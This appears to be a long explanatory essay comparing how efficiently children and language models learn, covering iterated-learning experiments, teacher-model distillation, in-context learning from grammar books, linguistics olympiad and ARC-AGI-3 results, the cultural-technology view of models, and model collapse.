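In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith published an experiment on how a language changes as people pass it on. They used random strings of syllables as the first names for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each volunteer studied the words for 14 pictures and then tried to name all 27. Their answers, including the mistakes, became the language that the next volunteer studied, and each chain continued for ten people. This procedure is called iterated learning.

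The languages became much easier to learn, but mainly because they lost words. In one chain only five words remained, including "tuge" for everything that moved sideways and "poi" for everything that moved in a spiral. Someone who had studied 14 pictures could now name the others, but could not tell a listener which sideways-moving object they meant. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can lose variety in a similar way.

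In a second version, the researchers removed duplicates from the study material, so that no volunteer saw the same word for two pictures. The languages still became easier to learn, but this time the words developed meaningful parts. In one language, words for black objects began with *n*, blue ones with *l* and most red ones with *r*, while the endings *-ki*, *-plo* and *-pilu* marked the movement. The volunteers created this system without intending to, while trying only to reproduce the language they had been given.

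A language built from reusable parts takes less data to learn. If 27 pictures have unrelated names, a learner has to memorise 27 words, but a fully regular language needs only nine parts, three each for colour, shape and movement. With ten options for each, 30 parts would cover 1,000 pictures. The experiment shows that a language can come to suit its learners without anyone planning it. The volunteers were adults who already spoke a language with meaningful parts, though, so infants might not produce the same structure.

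### Why chains of learners reveal their priors

In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish gave a mathematical explanation using a chain of Bayesian learners who all have the same prior. Each learner hears some sentences, chooses a language with probability equal to her degree of belief in it, and speaks that language to the next learner. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the probability that a learner chooses a given language approaches that language's prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever language the chain started with.

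Suppose there are only two languages, A and B, and every learner starts with an 80% belief in A. Each learner hears one sentence, which is typical of the speaker's language 90% of the time and of the other language 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives a 97% belief in A after a sentence typical of A, and 31% after one typical of B. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that the next learner chooses A is:

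0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31 ≈ 37%

The same calculation gives 57% for the second learner and 77% for the fifth, and the figure settles at 80%. If each learner heard more sentences, the figure would change more slowly but still settle at 80%.

The result depends on how learners choose a language. If they always pick the most probable one, a chain of learners can exaggerate a weak preference. Real children also learn from many people, and their languages have to be useful as well as easy to learn, a requirement that the first version of Kirby's experiment left out.

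### What this means for comparing children and models

A child's data efficiency therefore depends partly on the language she is learning, which generations of learners have shaped to suit people like her. The language at the start of Kirby's chains had randomly assigned words, so even the best learner could not have worked out the 13 words they hadn't studied.

A language model trains on the same languages, but those languages have evolved to suit human learners. A model whose learning biases differ from a child's may therefore need more text, even if it could learn just as efficiently from languages that suited it. The tenfold reduction in the data McCoy and Griffiths' network needed for artificial languages gives some idea of how much a good fit can help. Nobody has measured the equivalent reduction for children learning English.

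The same may be true of other inherited skills. People designed road signs, lane markings and steering wheels for human drivers, so in Patel's example, some of the teenager's advantage over a self-driving system may come from the design of cars and roads.

This makes the data gap weaker evidence that models are generally poor learners. Researchers could test it by passing a language along chains of language models until it suited them, then comparing how much data people and new models needed to learn it.

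### Models that write lessons for other models

Developers can improve a model's training data by having a stronger model write it. For TinyStories (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories with words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Models trained on these stories learned to write fluent and mostly coherent stories with fewer than 10 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of GPT-2 small. Frank suggests developers could extend this method to generate pictures and other sensory material for training small models.

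Microsoft researchers used a similar method for programming. In 2023 they trained a model called phi-1 on about 7 billion tokens, taken from web pages selected for educational value and from textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems on a standard programming test, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, a model twelve times its size trained on about a trillion tokens. Some of the exercises may have resembled the test problems, but phi-1 still beat StarCoder after the researchers removed the most similar exercises and retrained it.

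In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs, often its probabilities for the next token. Ordinary text might show the student only one continuation of "The cat sat on the", such as "mat". A teacher can supply probabilities for many continuations, such as 30% for "mat", 20% for "sofa" and 15% for "floor". The student would need to see the phrase about 320 times to estimate that 30% by counting, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

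### Counting the teacher's data

A teacher model can also score a student's work. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 small write more than 330,000 stories. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and further training made the student more likely to write high-scoring stories. A student trained on 90 million words before receiving this feedback ended up scoring higher than one trained on 500 million words without it. The researchers conclude that one million words of interactive learning improved the student's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary training.

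The saving is smaller than it sounds. The students trained on a 90-million-word collection, so the 410 million extra words were repeats of text that the first student had already read once. The one million words come to about three for each story, apparently one for each mark. They don't include the stories themselves, which could total up to 33 million tokens. The same teacher gave both the training marks and the final marks, so the student may partly have learned what that teacher rewards. After similar lessons, a student that had read 900 million words improved its score for keeping track of things in a story from 30.3% to 33.1%, but most of its other language scores hardly changed.

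Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from a teacher model in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*. They trained a small model on conversations between children and caregivers, then rewarded replies that a larger model rated highly. The rewards did not improve the small model's grammar and slightly lowered its accuracy at choosing a child's real reply over a random one. Training directly on pairs of real and random replies raised that accuracy from 64.3% to 68.4%. The lack of improvement in grammar fits the weak results from BabyLM's interaction track.

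The word count should also include the teacher's training text. If Llama 3.1 8B used as much training text as Llama 3, it trained on about 27,000 words for every word that its student saved. Such teachers can make training cheaper for a developer, who can use the same teacher for any number of students. But, as with the machine-written textbooks in Cosmopedia, a student's small word count is weak evidence of how efficiently models learn from scratch.

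A child's teachers also learned from other people, but from far fewer words than a teacher model did. By Frank's upper bound for a keen reader, two parents would together have taken in about 800 million words by age 20. Their child might hear another 60 million by age five, for a total of 860 million. The student and teacher models together were trained on about 13,000 times as many.

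## How quickly a trained model learns something new

So far the comparison has mostly been between children and models that start with random parameters. A model already trained on trillions of words is more like an adult who learns a new programming language after decades of preparation. If models learn inefficiently only because they start with no knowledge, a trained model should learn new material about as quickly as an educated adult.

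### Two ways for a trained model to learn

Suppose a company has invented its own programming language and wants a model to write programs in it. One option is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters. Developers collect tasks with good sample programs and continue the usual next-token training on them.

Reinforcement learning also changes the parameters, but it needs only a way to score answers. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, use a common version called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, a program scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

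advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight succeeds and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. A model that almost never succeeds at a skill therefore needs either a huge number of attempts or human examples to start from.

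The other option is in-context learning, in which the company puts the language's manual into the model's input, followed by a request for a program. As the model processes this text, it calculates temporary numbers for each token. A mechanism called attention lets the numbers for later tokens draw on those for earlier ones, so when the model writes a loop, it can use the page of the manual about loops. The model's parameters don't change.

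A change to the parameters affects every later session and every copy of the model. After in-context learning, the computer discards the temporary numbers, so the next session starts with no trace of the manual unless someone supplies it again or supplies the model's notes on it.

### Patel's argument about added skills

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that trained models still learn new skills inefficiently, since developers need at least hundreds of experts for each one. He points out that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while the training method GRPO has a model attempt far more tasks, each hundreds or thousands of times. He adds that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with robots.

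One reply is that a trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface, the set of commands through which one program uses another, after reading its documentation once. It doesn't need sample answers written by experts or thousands of attempts. Both claims can be true, because Patel's is about changes to parameters and the reply is about in-context learning.

Neither comparison is quite fair. Patel counts the data that developers use, which may be more than a model needs. Developers also want a model to handle almost every customer's version of a task reliably, whereas someone who has taken one course is still a beginner. The interface example instead favors the model, because a new interface usually resembles many in the training data. An experienced programmer has also seen similar interfaces, but far fewer. It would be fairer to give a person and a model the same unfamiliar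 material, then test both on it.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

In 2024, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published a test called Machine Translation from One Book. They used Kalamang, a Papuan language that barely appears on the web but for which a linguist had written a 500-page grammar. The models had to translate new sentences using material from the grammar, along with a word list and some translated sentences. A human linguist did the same task.

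*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives chrF scores for translation from English into Kalamang. chrF, which runs from 0 to 100, compares short sequences of letters in a translation with those in a correct one. The best model in the original study scored 45.8 and the linguist scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, later scored 59.1.

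*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found several weaknesses in this comparison, which seemed to show human-level learning from a single book. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the linguist could have learned from them while translating. The paper also separated the book's example sentences and word lists from its explanations of grammar. The table gives its results for a smaller Gemini model, scored with a stricter version of chrF that takes word order into account.

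| Material in the input | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word lists only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples and word lists make up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of the improvement. Models given the whole book still translated into Kalamang better than models given only those parts, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to the whole book containing more of the words in the test. Translation into Kalamang is also a better test of what a model has learned than translation into English. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) explains that a model that knows the meanings of a few words can often put together a sensible English sentence because it already knows English so well.

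Later experiments mostly agree. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the Kalamang test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it scored 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with translated sentences alone and 58.2 with both. Jonathan Hus and Antonios Anastasopoulos extended the test to 16 languages. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of this research, describes some of the resulting translations into English as almost usable. But Shaw and colleagues note that in all but three cases the model did better with the dictionary and example sentences than when it also had the full book.

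Models can learn something from explanations, however. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, invented languages by enciphering French and Latin, so that the models could not already know them. Grammatical explanations helped, but less as the grammar became more complicated. Fine-tuning on worked examples of applying grammatical rules improved the results, though the improvement carried over poorly to unfamiliar kinds of grammar.

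Children learn their first language without a grammar book, so learning mainly from examples is not a sign of poor data efficiency. But it makes the Kalamang scores weak evidence that a model can study a textbook as a linguist would.

Shaw and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with a linguist on Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in and around northeast Nigeria but little presence online. Neither had much prior knowledge of Kanuri, and both could use a dictionary and a 373-page grammar. The researchers also tested the model with only the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences. They compared the translations with native speakers' translations. On their scale for meaning, a score of 100 would mean a judge preferred the translation as often as a native speaker's.

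| Translator | chrF | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with no materials | 13.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 with the whole grammar | 17.7 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 with the example sentences | 19.2 | 29 |
| Linguist with the whole grammar | 19.3 | 27 |

Given the same material, the model did about as well as the linguist, but neither did well. The comparison used only one linguist and 102 sentences, so the small differences in meaning could easily be due to chance.

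### The linguistics olympiad

The International Linguistics Olympiad provides a comparison with far more people. In one type of problem, secondary school students get a few sentences with translations, in a language they have probably never seen, and have to work out the rules and translate new sentences. In 2026, 255 contestants from 46 countries had six hours to solve five problems.

In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave the same new problems to language models. Olympiad jury members marked five sets of answers much as they mark the students', without knowing which model had written each set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, enough for a gold medal and fourth place. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

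Smaller models did much worse. The researchers combined the answers of four mid-sized models, using the best-scoring model for each task, but the combination scored only 20.3, while half of the students scored above about 35. Two small systems from an open competition, which had to run on a single modest graphics chip within 30 minutes, scored 5.9 and 2.5.

Prior knowledge of the languages probably explains little of the best model's success. All five languages are rare online. When the researchers removed the languages' names and background information, Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score fell only from 60.1 to 57.2, well within the margin of error. The model may have learned from earlier olympiad problems during training, but students also prepare by solving them.

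The jury noticed that students tended to build one compact explanation of all the data, while models often worked question by question and sometimes gave contradictory explanations. None of the models identified the part *-a-* in certain past-tense verbs of Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, and some gave needlessly complicated rules to cover single words. The researchers had asked for a separate explanation of each answer, which probably encouraged the inconsistency.

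The model beat nearly all the students when given the same few examples, which is strong evidence that a trained model doesn't always need far more data than a person to learn something new. But a six-hour contest tests how well someone can work out a small set of rules, and most jobs also require people to remember and build on what they learn over months.

### Learning from manuals and rule books

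Models have had more trouble with longer material. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of documents containing new or obscure information, such as the laws of a fictional country, a product manual or the rules of an invented programming language. Ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks based on these documents, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A model that wasn't given the documents solved less than 1%, so the tasks did require learning from the documents.

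Models did worst on tasks that required discovering laws in experimental data or working within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of them. A large share of the failures occurred because models ignored information in the documents.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The scores are also hard to compare with a person's, because the tasks are demanding and the experts wrote an average of almost 17 marking criteria per task. But the scores suggest that a model's ability to learn a simple interface from one reading is a poor guide to how well it will follow a long manual with many interacting rules.

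### What the model keeps

A model that translates a language with reference material may retain little of that language once the material is removed. Šnajdr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to translate languages with the help of dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, then tested it on Kalamang, which was not part of its training. The model had learned to use these aids without learning Kalamang itself. With them, it correctly translated one sentence as "Granny Ruslan's grandmother is still strong," but without them it produced "Nina Ruslan speaks a strong word."

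They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on correct translations. On varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language included in the training, this copy scored 60 with the aids and 46 without them, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 52 and 30. Fine-tuning therefore stored more of the language in the parameters, but it also made the model worse at learning from new material. On five unfamiliar languages, the fine-tuned copy averaged only 9 with the aids, half the original model's score, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning averaged 27.

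Fine-tuning can also teach a fact too narrowly. A model fine-tuned on "Marta is Jonas's teacher" may fail to name Marta's pupil, though it can usually do so when the sentence is in its input. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly than fine-tuning on the same data, although fine-tuned models sometimes reverse relations like this one correctly. The paper suggests first having the model draw inferences from the material in context, then adding them to the fine-tuning data.

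Lasting learning doesn't always take a lot of data. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model on about 1,200 pairs of sentences from the Kalamang book in an hour on one graphics chip. It scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, while Gemini scored 26.6 with the same sentences in its input. Gemini did better at translation into English, scoring 33.1 against the small model's 28.6. The small model was designed for translation, which probably helped, as fine-tuning Gemini gave scores 6 to 12 points lower than these.

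Patel's argument is therefore strongest for lasting skills. A person who reads a manual still knows much of it the next day, and learning it rarely makes her worse at reading other manuals. Current models can learn quickly within a session, but storing what they learned in their parameters takes extra training that may generalise poorly or damage other abilities.

### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

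In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a more careful version of Patel's definition. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from what it already knows. By this definition, a chess program that plays well only because it has practised millions of games is skilled but not necessarily intelligent.

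Chollet's ARC tests apply this idea. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level is the number of actions needed by people playing the game for the first time, divided by the number the model needs, and then squared. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human reference gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

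People can solve all of the games, but every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Newer models have since done much better.

A model's score also depends on the harness, the program that connects it to the game. The harness describes the current screen to the model and passes the model's chosen actions back. It can also control what stays in the model's input as the game goes on. This may greatly help a model that would otherwise lose track of what it has tried, so people can disagree about how much of the score to credit to the model.

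A person's memory is part of the person, so there is a good case for counting a general memory system as part of the learner. The case would be weaker if the system's designers had adapted it to games like these.

The score counts only actions during the test, whereas Chollet's definition also takes account of earlier experience. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games beforehand. People also bring earlier experience, and Dubey and colleagues found that they rely heavily on what they already know about ladders, keys and monsters. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how quickly a prepared learner adapts, but not how much data its preparation took.

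### Learning to drive

Driving is a harder test because the skill has to last and mistakes are dangerous. Patel's teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice, but she has already spent about 93,000 hours, at 16 waking hours a day, learning how objects move, how far away they are and what other people are likely to do.

By contrast, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. A teenager who averages 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in her 20 hours, so Waymo's total equals the practice of more than 300,000 learners. This comparison exaggerates the difference in data efficiency, because many of those miles came after the cars could already drive well. Waymo also needs its cars to be much safer than a new teenage driver, and it takes a lot of driving to encounter the rare emergencies that matter for safety.

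Byrnes agrees that the teenager's earlier life should count, so in his equal-data comparison a general learning program gets 18 years' worth of other experience before its 30 hours of driving. He argues that if any known program could then drive as well as a person, somebody would already have used it, because this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

The absence of such a car is evidence, but it isn't conclusive. A program that learned this way might need a network too large for a car's computer, so companies would have little reason to build one even if it worked. Researchers could avoid that problem by testing in a simulator, with the network running in a data centre. They would train a large model on varied video and virtual worlds without any driving practice, then give it 30 hours of driving in the simulator. A fair comparison would test newly licensed teenagers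 on the same simulated roads.

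## Whether models rely on the volume of the cultural record

A large model brings a vast cultural record to any new task, much as a teenager brings 16 years of life to her first driving lesson. Premise 4 is that the volume of that record explains the model's adult-level performance, and premise 5 is that such a learner cannot extend the record by itself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and several colleagues have developed a related view into a general account of what large models are.

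### Large models as a cultural technology

Farrell and colleagues compare large models with two kinds of earlier invention. Writing, print and internet search gave people access to what others had recorded. Markets and bureaucracies condense information that no single person could take in. For example, a café owner who sees the price of coffee rise can change her order without knowing anything about the harvest. Large models do both, since they condense an enormous body of text and let people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues conclude that simply enlarging such models will not turn them into intelligent agents.

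In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi extended the argument. They describe prices, census categories and language models as "coarse-grainings", summaries that leave out most of the detail. A statistical model optimized for average performance loses some accuracy in rare situations to gain more in common ones. This trade-off harms people who are poorly represented in the training text and anyone with a genuinely new problem.

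One reader objected that Farrell and colleagues list examples of social and cultural technologies without giving a criterion for inclusion. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) counts a technology as cultural if it changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. Shalizi also borrows historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which dies with its owner, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored. The alphabet is an example of intellect, since millions of people have learned it who could never have invented it. In Shalizi's view, large models provide stored intellect but no live intelligence.

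Leif Weatherby disagrees with Gopnik for a different reason. According to *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), he thinks the most important properties of language do not depend on its connection to the world, so a model's lack of contact with the world matters less to him.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with a library catalogue is that it describes where a model's information comes from and what people use it for, neither of which establishes how well the model learns. In the olympiad problems, Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few sentences, which no catalogue could do.

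The account combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Models learn mainly from what other people have produced.
- How well a model knows something depends on how often people have recorded it.
- Models cannot go beyond the record.

Models learn mainly from other people's output when they train on text, but less so in reinforcement learning. When a program tests a model's code by running it, the result is information that nobody had written down. AlphaZero went further and learned from games against itself.

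### How often a fact has to appear

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used trivia questions to test how a model's knowledge of a fact relates to how often the fact appears in its training data. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On average, accuracy was about ten percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in documents.

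These counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about obscure facts might also be harder for other reasons. To rule this out, the researchers deleted every matching document for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. It did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, because the original model had mostly got them wrong too.

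Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain why rare facts are hard to learn. Training adjusts the parameters each time a fact appears, so a rare fact produces only a few adjustments, and later training on other text can overwrite them. A model can also reduce its average penalty by predicting something typical, such as "peasant" when it has to complete a sentence about an obscure person in 18th-century France.

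A larger collection helps by repeating rare facts more often. A fact that comes up once in every 10 billion tokens would appear about 15 times in a training set of 150 billion tokens, and about 1,500 times in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times its actual size, to do as well as people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. This is a very long extrapolation, and the comparison was unfair because the people could read a passage containing the answer. When they gave other models the relevant passage, the models did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones, as people did. Models therefore need repetition to store facts in their parameters, but not to learn in context.

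### How many repetitions it takes to fill a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied repetition under more controlled conditions. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then trained models only on short biographies of these people and measured in bits how much the models had learned. A birth date contains about 16 bits, because they chose each one from 67,200 possibilities.

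When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes stored about two bits per parameter, so a birth date took up eight parameters. When each fact came up 100 times, they stored about one bit per parameter. These figures are for filling a model to capacity, which takes more repetition than learning a single fact. They also imply that size can replace some repetition, since a model with twice as many parameters could store the same facts after 100 exposures to each.

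Even 100 exposures is a lot for a birth date, since a person can remember a friend's birthday after hearing it a few times, although nobody could remember millions of them. But the comparison is unfair to the models, because they started with random parameters and also had to learn how English sentences work from the biographies.

More text does not always help. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text. Models that had 100 exposures to each useful fact stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without the useless text. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half.

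Developers can also get repetition from a small collection. In one version of the experiment, a language model wrote each biography in 40 ways, so 25 passes through the text provided 1,000 exposures to each biography. A huge collection is a convenient source of repetition, but premise 4 is wrong if it means that repetition requires one.

### What newer models store and recall

Frequency still matters for newer models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that, across 16 models, recall was better in larger models and on topics people had written more about. The study tested only recall of scholarly references and had to estimate how often each topic appeared in the training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models learn more of the facts that rarely appear online.

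However, the main difficulty may have moved from storing facts to recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had stored over 95% of them. Failures of recall mostly involved rare facts and questions that reversed the usual direction, such as asking for a book's author when the text had listed the author's books. Letting the models reason before answering improved recall. Stronger models may need fewer repetitions to store a fact, or their larger training sets may repeat it more often.

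Facts that appear only once may be valuable in another way. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that models' capacity for discovery is positively associated with facts that occur exactly once in their training data. If the link is causal, a large collection also helps by including more unusual material, which is closer to how a well-read person benefits from a library.

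### Drawing a circle with a teapot

The best-known experiments on whether models can go beyond the record come from Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They asked children, adults and models to solve everyday problems without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot works because its round bottom can be traced. In a separate test of familiar associations, they asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

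The table gives the share of expected answers. There were always three options, so guessing would score 33%.

| Participants | Familiar association | Unusual tool |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, from Google | 74.8% | 45.7% |
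| text-davinci-003, from OpenAI | 59.9% | 8.9% |

All five models did worse when they had to choose an unusual tool, while adults did better. The children watched animations and the models received only text, but Yiu and colleagues say children also succeed with a written description.

These scores are weak evidence for a permanent limit. GPT-4 came within ten points of the children, a gap that chance could explain, while an earlier model from the same company scored below 10%. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu says that models cannot change or improve on conventional wisdom as a young human can. That claim is stronger than the paper's full title, which ends with "yet" in brackets.

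### Finding out what makes a machine work

Another series of experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called "blickets", on it. Some machines turn on with a single blicket, and others require a combination.

Suppose a girl puts a red block on a machine, then a blue block by itself, and nothing happens. When she puts both on together, the machine lights up. She has learned that these two blocks work together and, more generally, that this kind of machine needs a combination. With a new machine of the same kind and six new blocks, she can skip the single blocks and start with the 15 possible pairs.

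Four-year-olds who could play freely with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then gave models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, written descriptions of the children's results. The models failed to infer the general principle. Two reinforcement learning programs also struggled, even after training on all the possible principles.

The language models had to interpret someone else's experiments, so this tested inference but not whether they could choose useful experiments themselves. Some models also cited the researchers' published articles on blickets as the source of their answers. A fair test of current models would therefore need a new machine and new rules.

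Another limitation is that these experiments date from 2023. Newer models do far better on related tasks, including the olympiad problems and ARC-AGI-3, so the experiments are not good evidence of what models cannot do in 2026.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of whether a model can go beyond the record, because there is no known solution to copy and other people can check the proof. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of 68 (3%) open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős in a run with a fixed budget.

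In October 2026 OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says results without such proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to count all 722 as discoveries. Even when a manuscript includes a Lean proof, mathematicians need to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had already proved it.

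One correct and original proof is enough to refute the claim that models cannot go beyond the record at all. Yiu and colleagues might reply that such a proof only combines known methods. They distinguish innovation from simple extensions of what someone already knows, such as inferring that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf. But mathematicians also combine known methods, so a definition of innovation that excluded such proofs would exclude much of their work.

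A narrower version of the claim is still defensible. Yiu and colleagues were writing about models that learn from the statistics of text and images, and they accept that reinforcement learning can come closer to how people investigate the world. If recent models succeed at mathematics largely because they practiced with checked answers, text alone may still be insufficient. Mathematics also requires no contact with the physical world, so success at it does not show that a model could discover how an unfamiliar machine works.

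Some supporters of the cultural-technology view think models could contribute something new. Farrell and colleagues think models might reveal connections between fields that no individual has noticed. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that new combinations could lead to substantial innovation, but warns that models may preserve existing norms and biases by reproducing them around the world.

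*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) considers whether models can go beyond producing a new solution and also recognise and explain how it improves on earlier ones, so that others can build on it. A long formal proof that nobody understands might add little to what mathematicians can do next, even though it is correct.

### How much people owe to the record

People also depend on inherited culture, as the fate of Franklin's expedition illustrates. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success as a species more to inherited culture than to individual intelligence. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, then let the solid part sit for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, but the remaining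 poison can cause illness years later. A cook who only boiled the root would probably never connect the illness with how she prepared it.

People seem well prepared to learn recipes like this. Yiu and colleagues describe overimitation, in which children and adults copy even the steps of a procedure that have no effect on the result. This wastes effort on a simple task but protects a manioc cook, who cannot tell which steps matter. Someone who found the same habit in a language model might take it as a sign of poor understanding.

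Dependence on culture therefore does not prove that individuals learn poorly on their own. But a Tukanoan girl, like Amundsen, can learn what she needs from a few people, without thousands of written accounts.

### Separating weak learning from learning on a larger scale

The fact that models learn frequent things better does not show whether they need so much text for repetition or for breadth. People also remember the capital of France more reliably than the capital of Burkina Faso, partly because they have heard it more often. The important difference is how many times people and models each have to encounter the same thing to learn it.

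Developers could test this by cutting a large collection to a tenth of its size in two ways. One model would train on every document about a tenth of the subjects, and another on a tenth of the documents about every subject. If volume mainly provides breadth, the second model should do almost as well as one trained on the full collection, because a good learner would not need so much repetition. If volume makes up for slow learning, the second model should do worse on most subjects, while the first should still do well on the subjects it kept.

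The existing evidence suggests that models learn facts slowly. At BLOOM's average rate, a tenfold cut in the documents about each subject would lower its score on trivia questions by about ten points. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also needed a lot of repetition to use their full capacity. But both studies tested models that are small or old by current standards, and neither measured how many repetitions people would need.

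Researchers could compare adults and models directly by using biographies of invented people. Adults would read 50 biographies once, three times or ten times, and researchers would fine-tune a large trained model on them the same number of times. A week later, the adults would answer questions from memory. The model would answer the same questions without the biographies in its input, after further training on unrelated material to give it a chance to forget. If the model needed 100 times as many readings to match the adults' scores, the volume of the record would be compensating for weak learning. If it needed about the same number, the trillions of words in its training data would mostly reflect how much more it had learned than the adults. A second version could teach both groups an unfamiliar card game, since adult performance depends on skills as well as facts.

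## Whether populations of models can build a culture of their own

A single model can contribute a new proof, but human culture grows because other people keep good ideas and build on them. Premise 5 holds that learners like today's models cannot do this by themselves. The simplest test is to let models learn from each other's output for several generations, and in the first such experiments the models got worse.

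### How repeated copying loses variety

Researchers call this decline model collapse. Models lose diversity and accuracy when they train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. This can happen even when every learner does its job well. Suppose the heights of adults in a city follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A statistician measures M people and works out their average height and the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. She passes only those two numbers to the next statistician, who draws M imaginary people from the matching bell curve, works out a new average and variance, and passes those on.

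Any sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so the variance tends to come out too small. If each statistician divides the sum of the squared distances by M, the expected variance shrinks by the same factor every time:

expected variance after n generations = original variance × (1 − 1/M)^n

With M = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With M = 10,000, about 99% remains.

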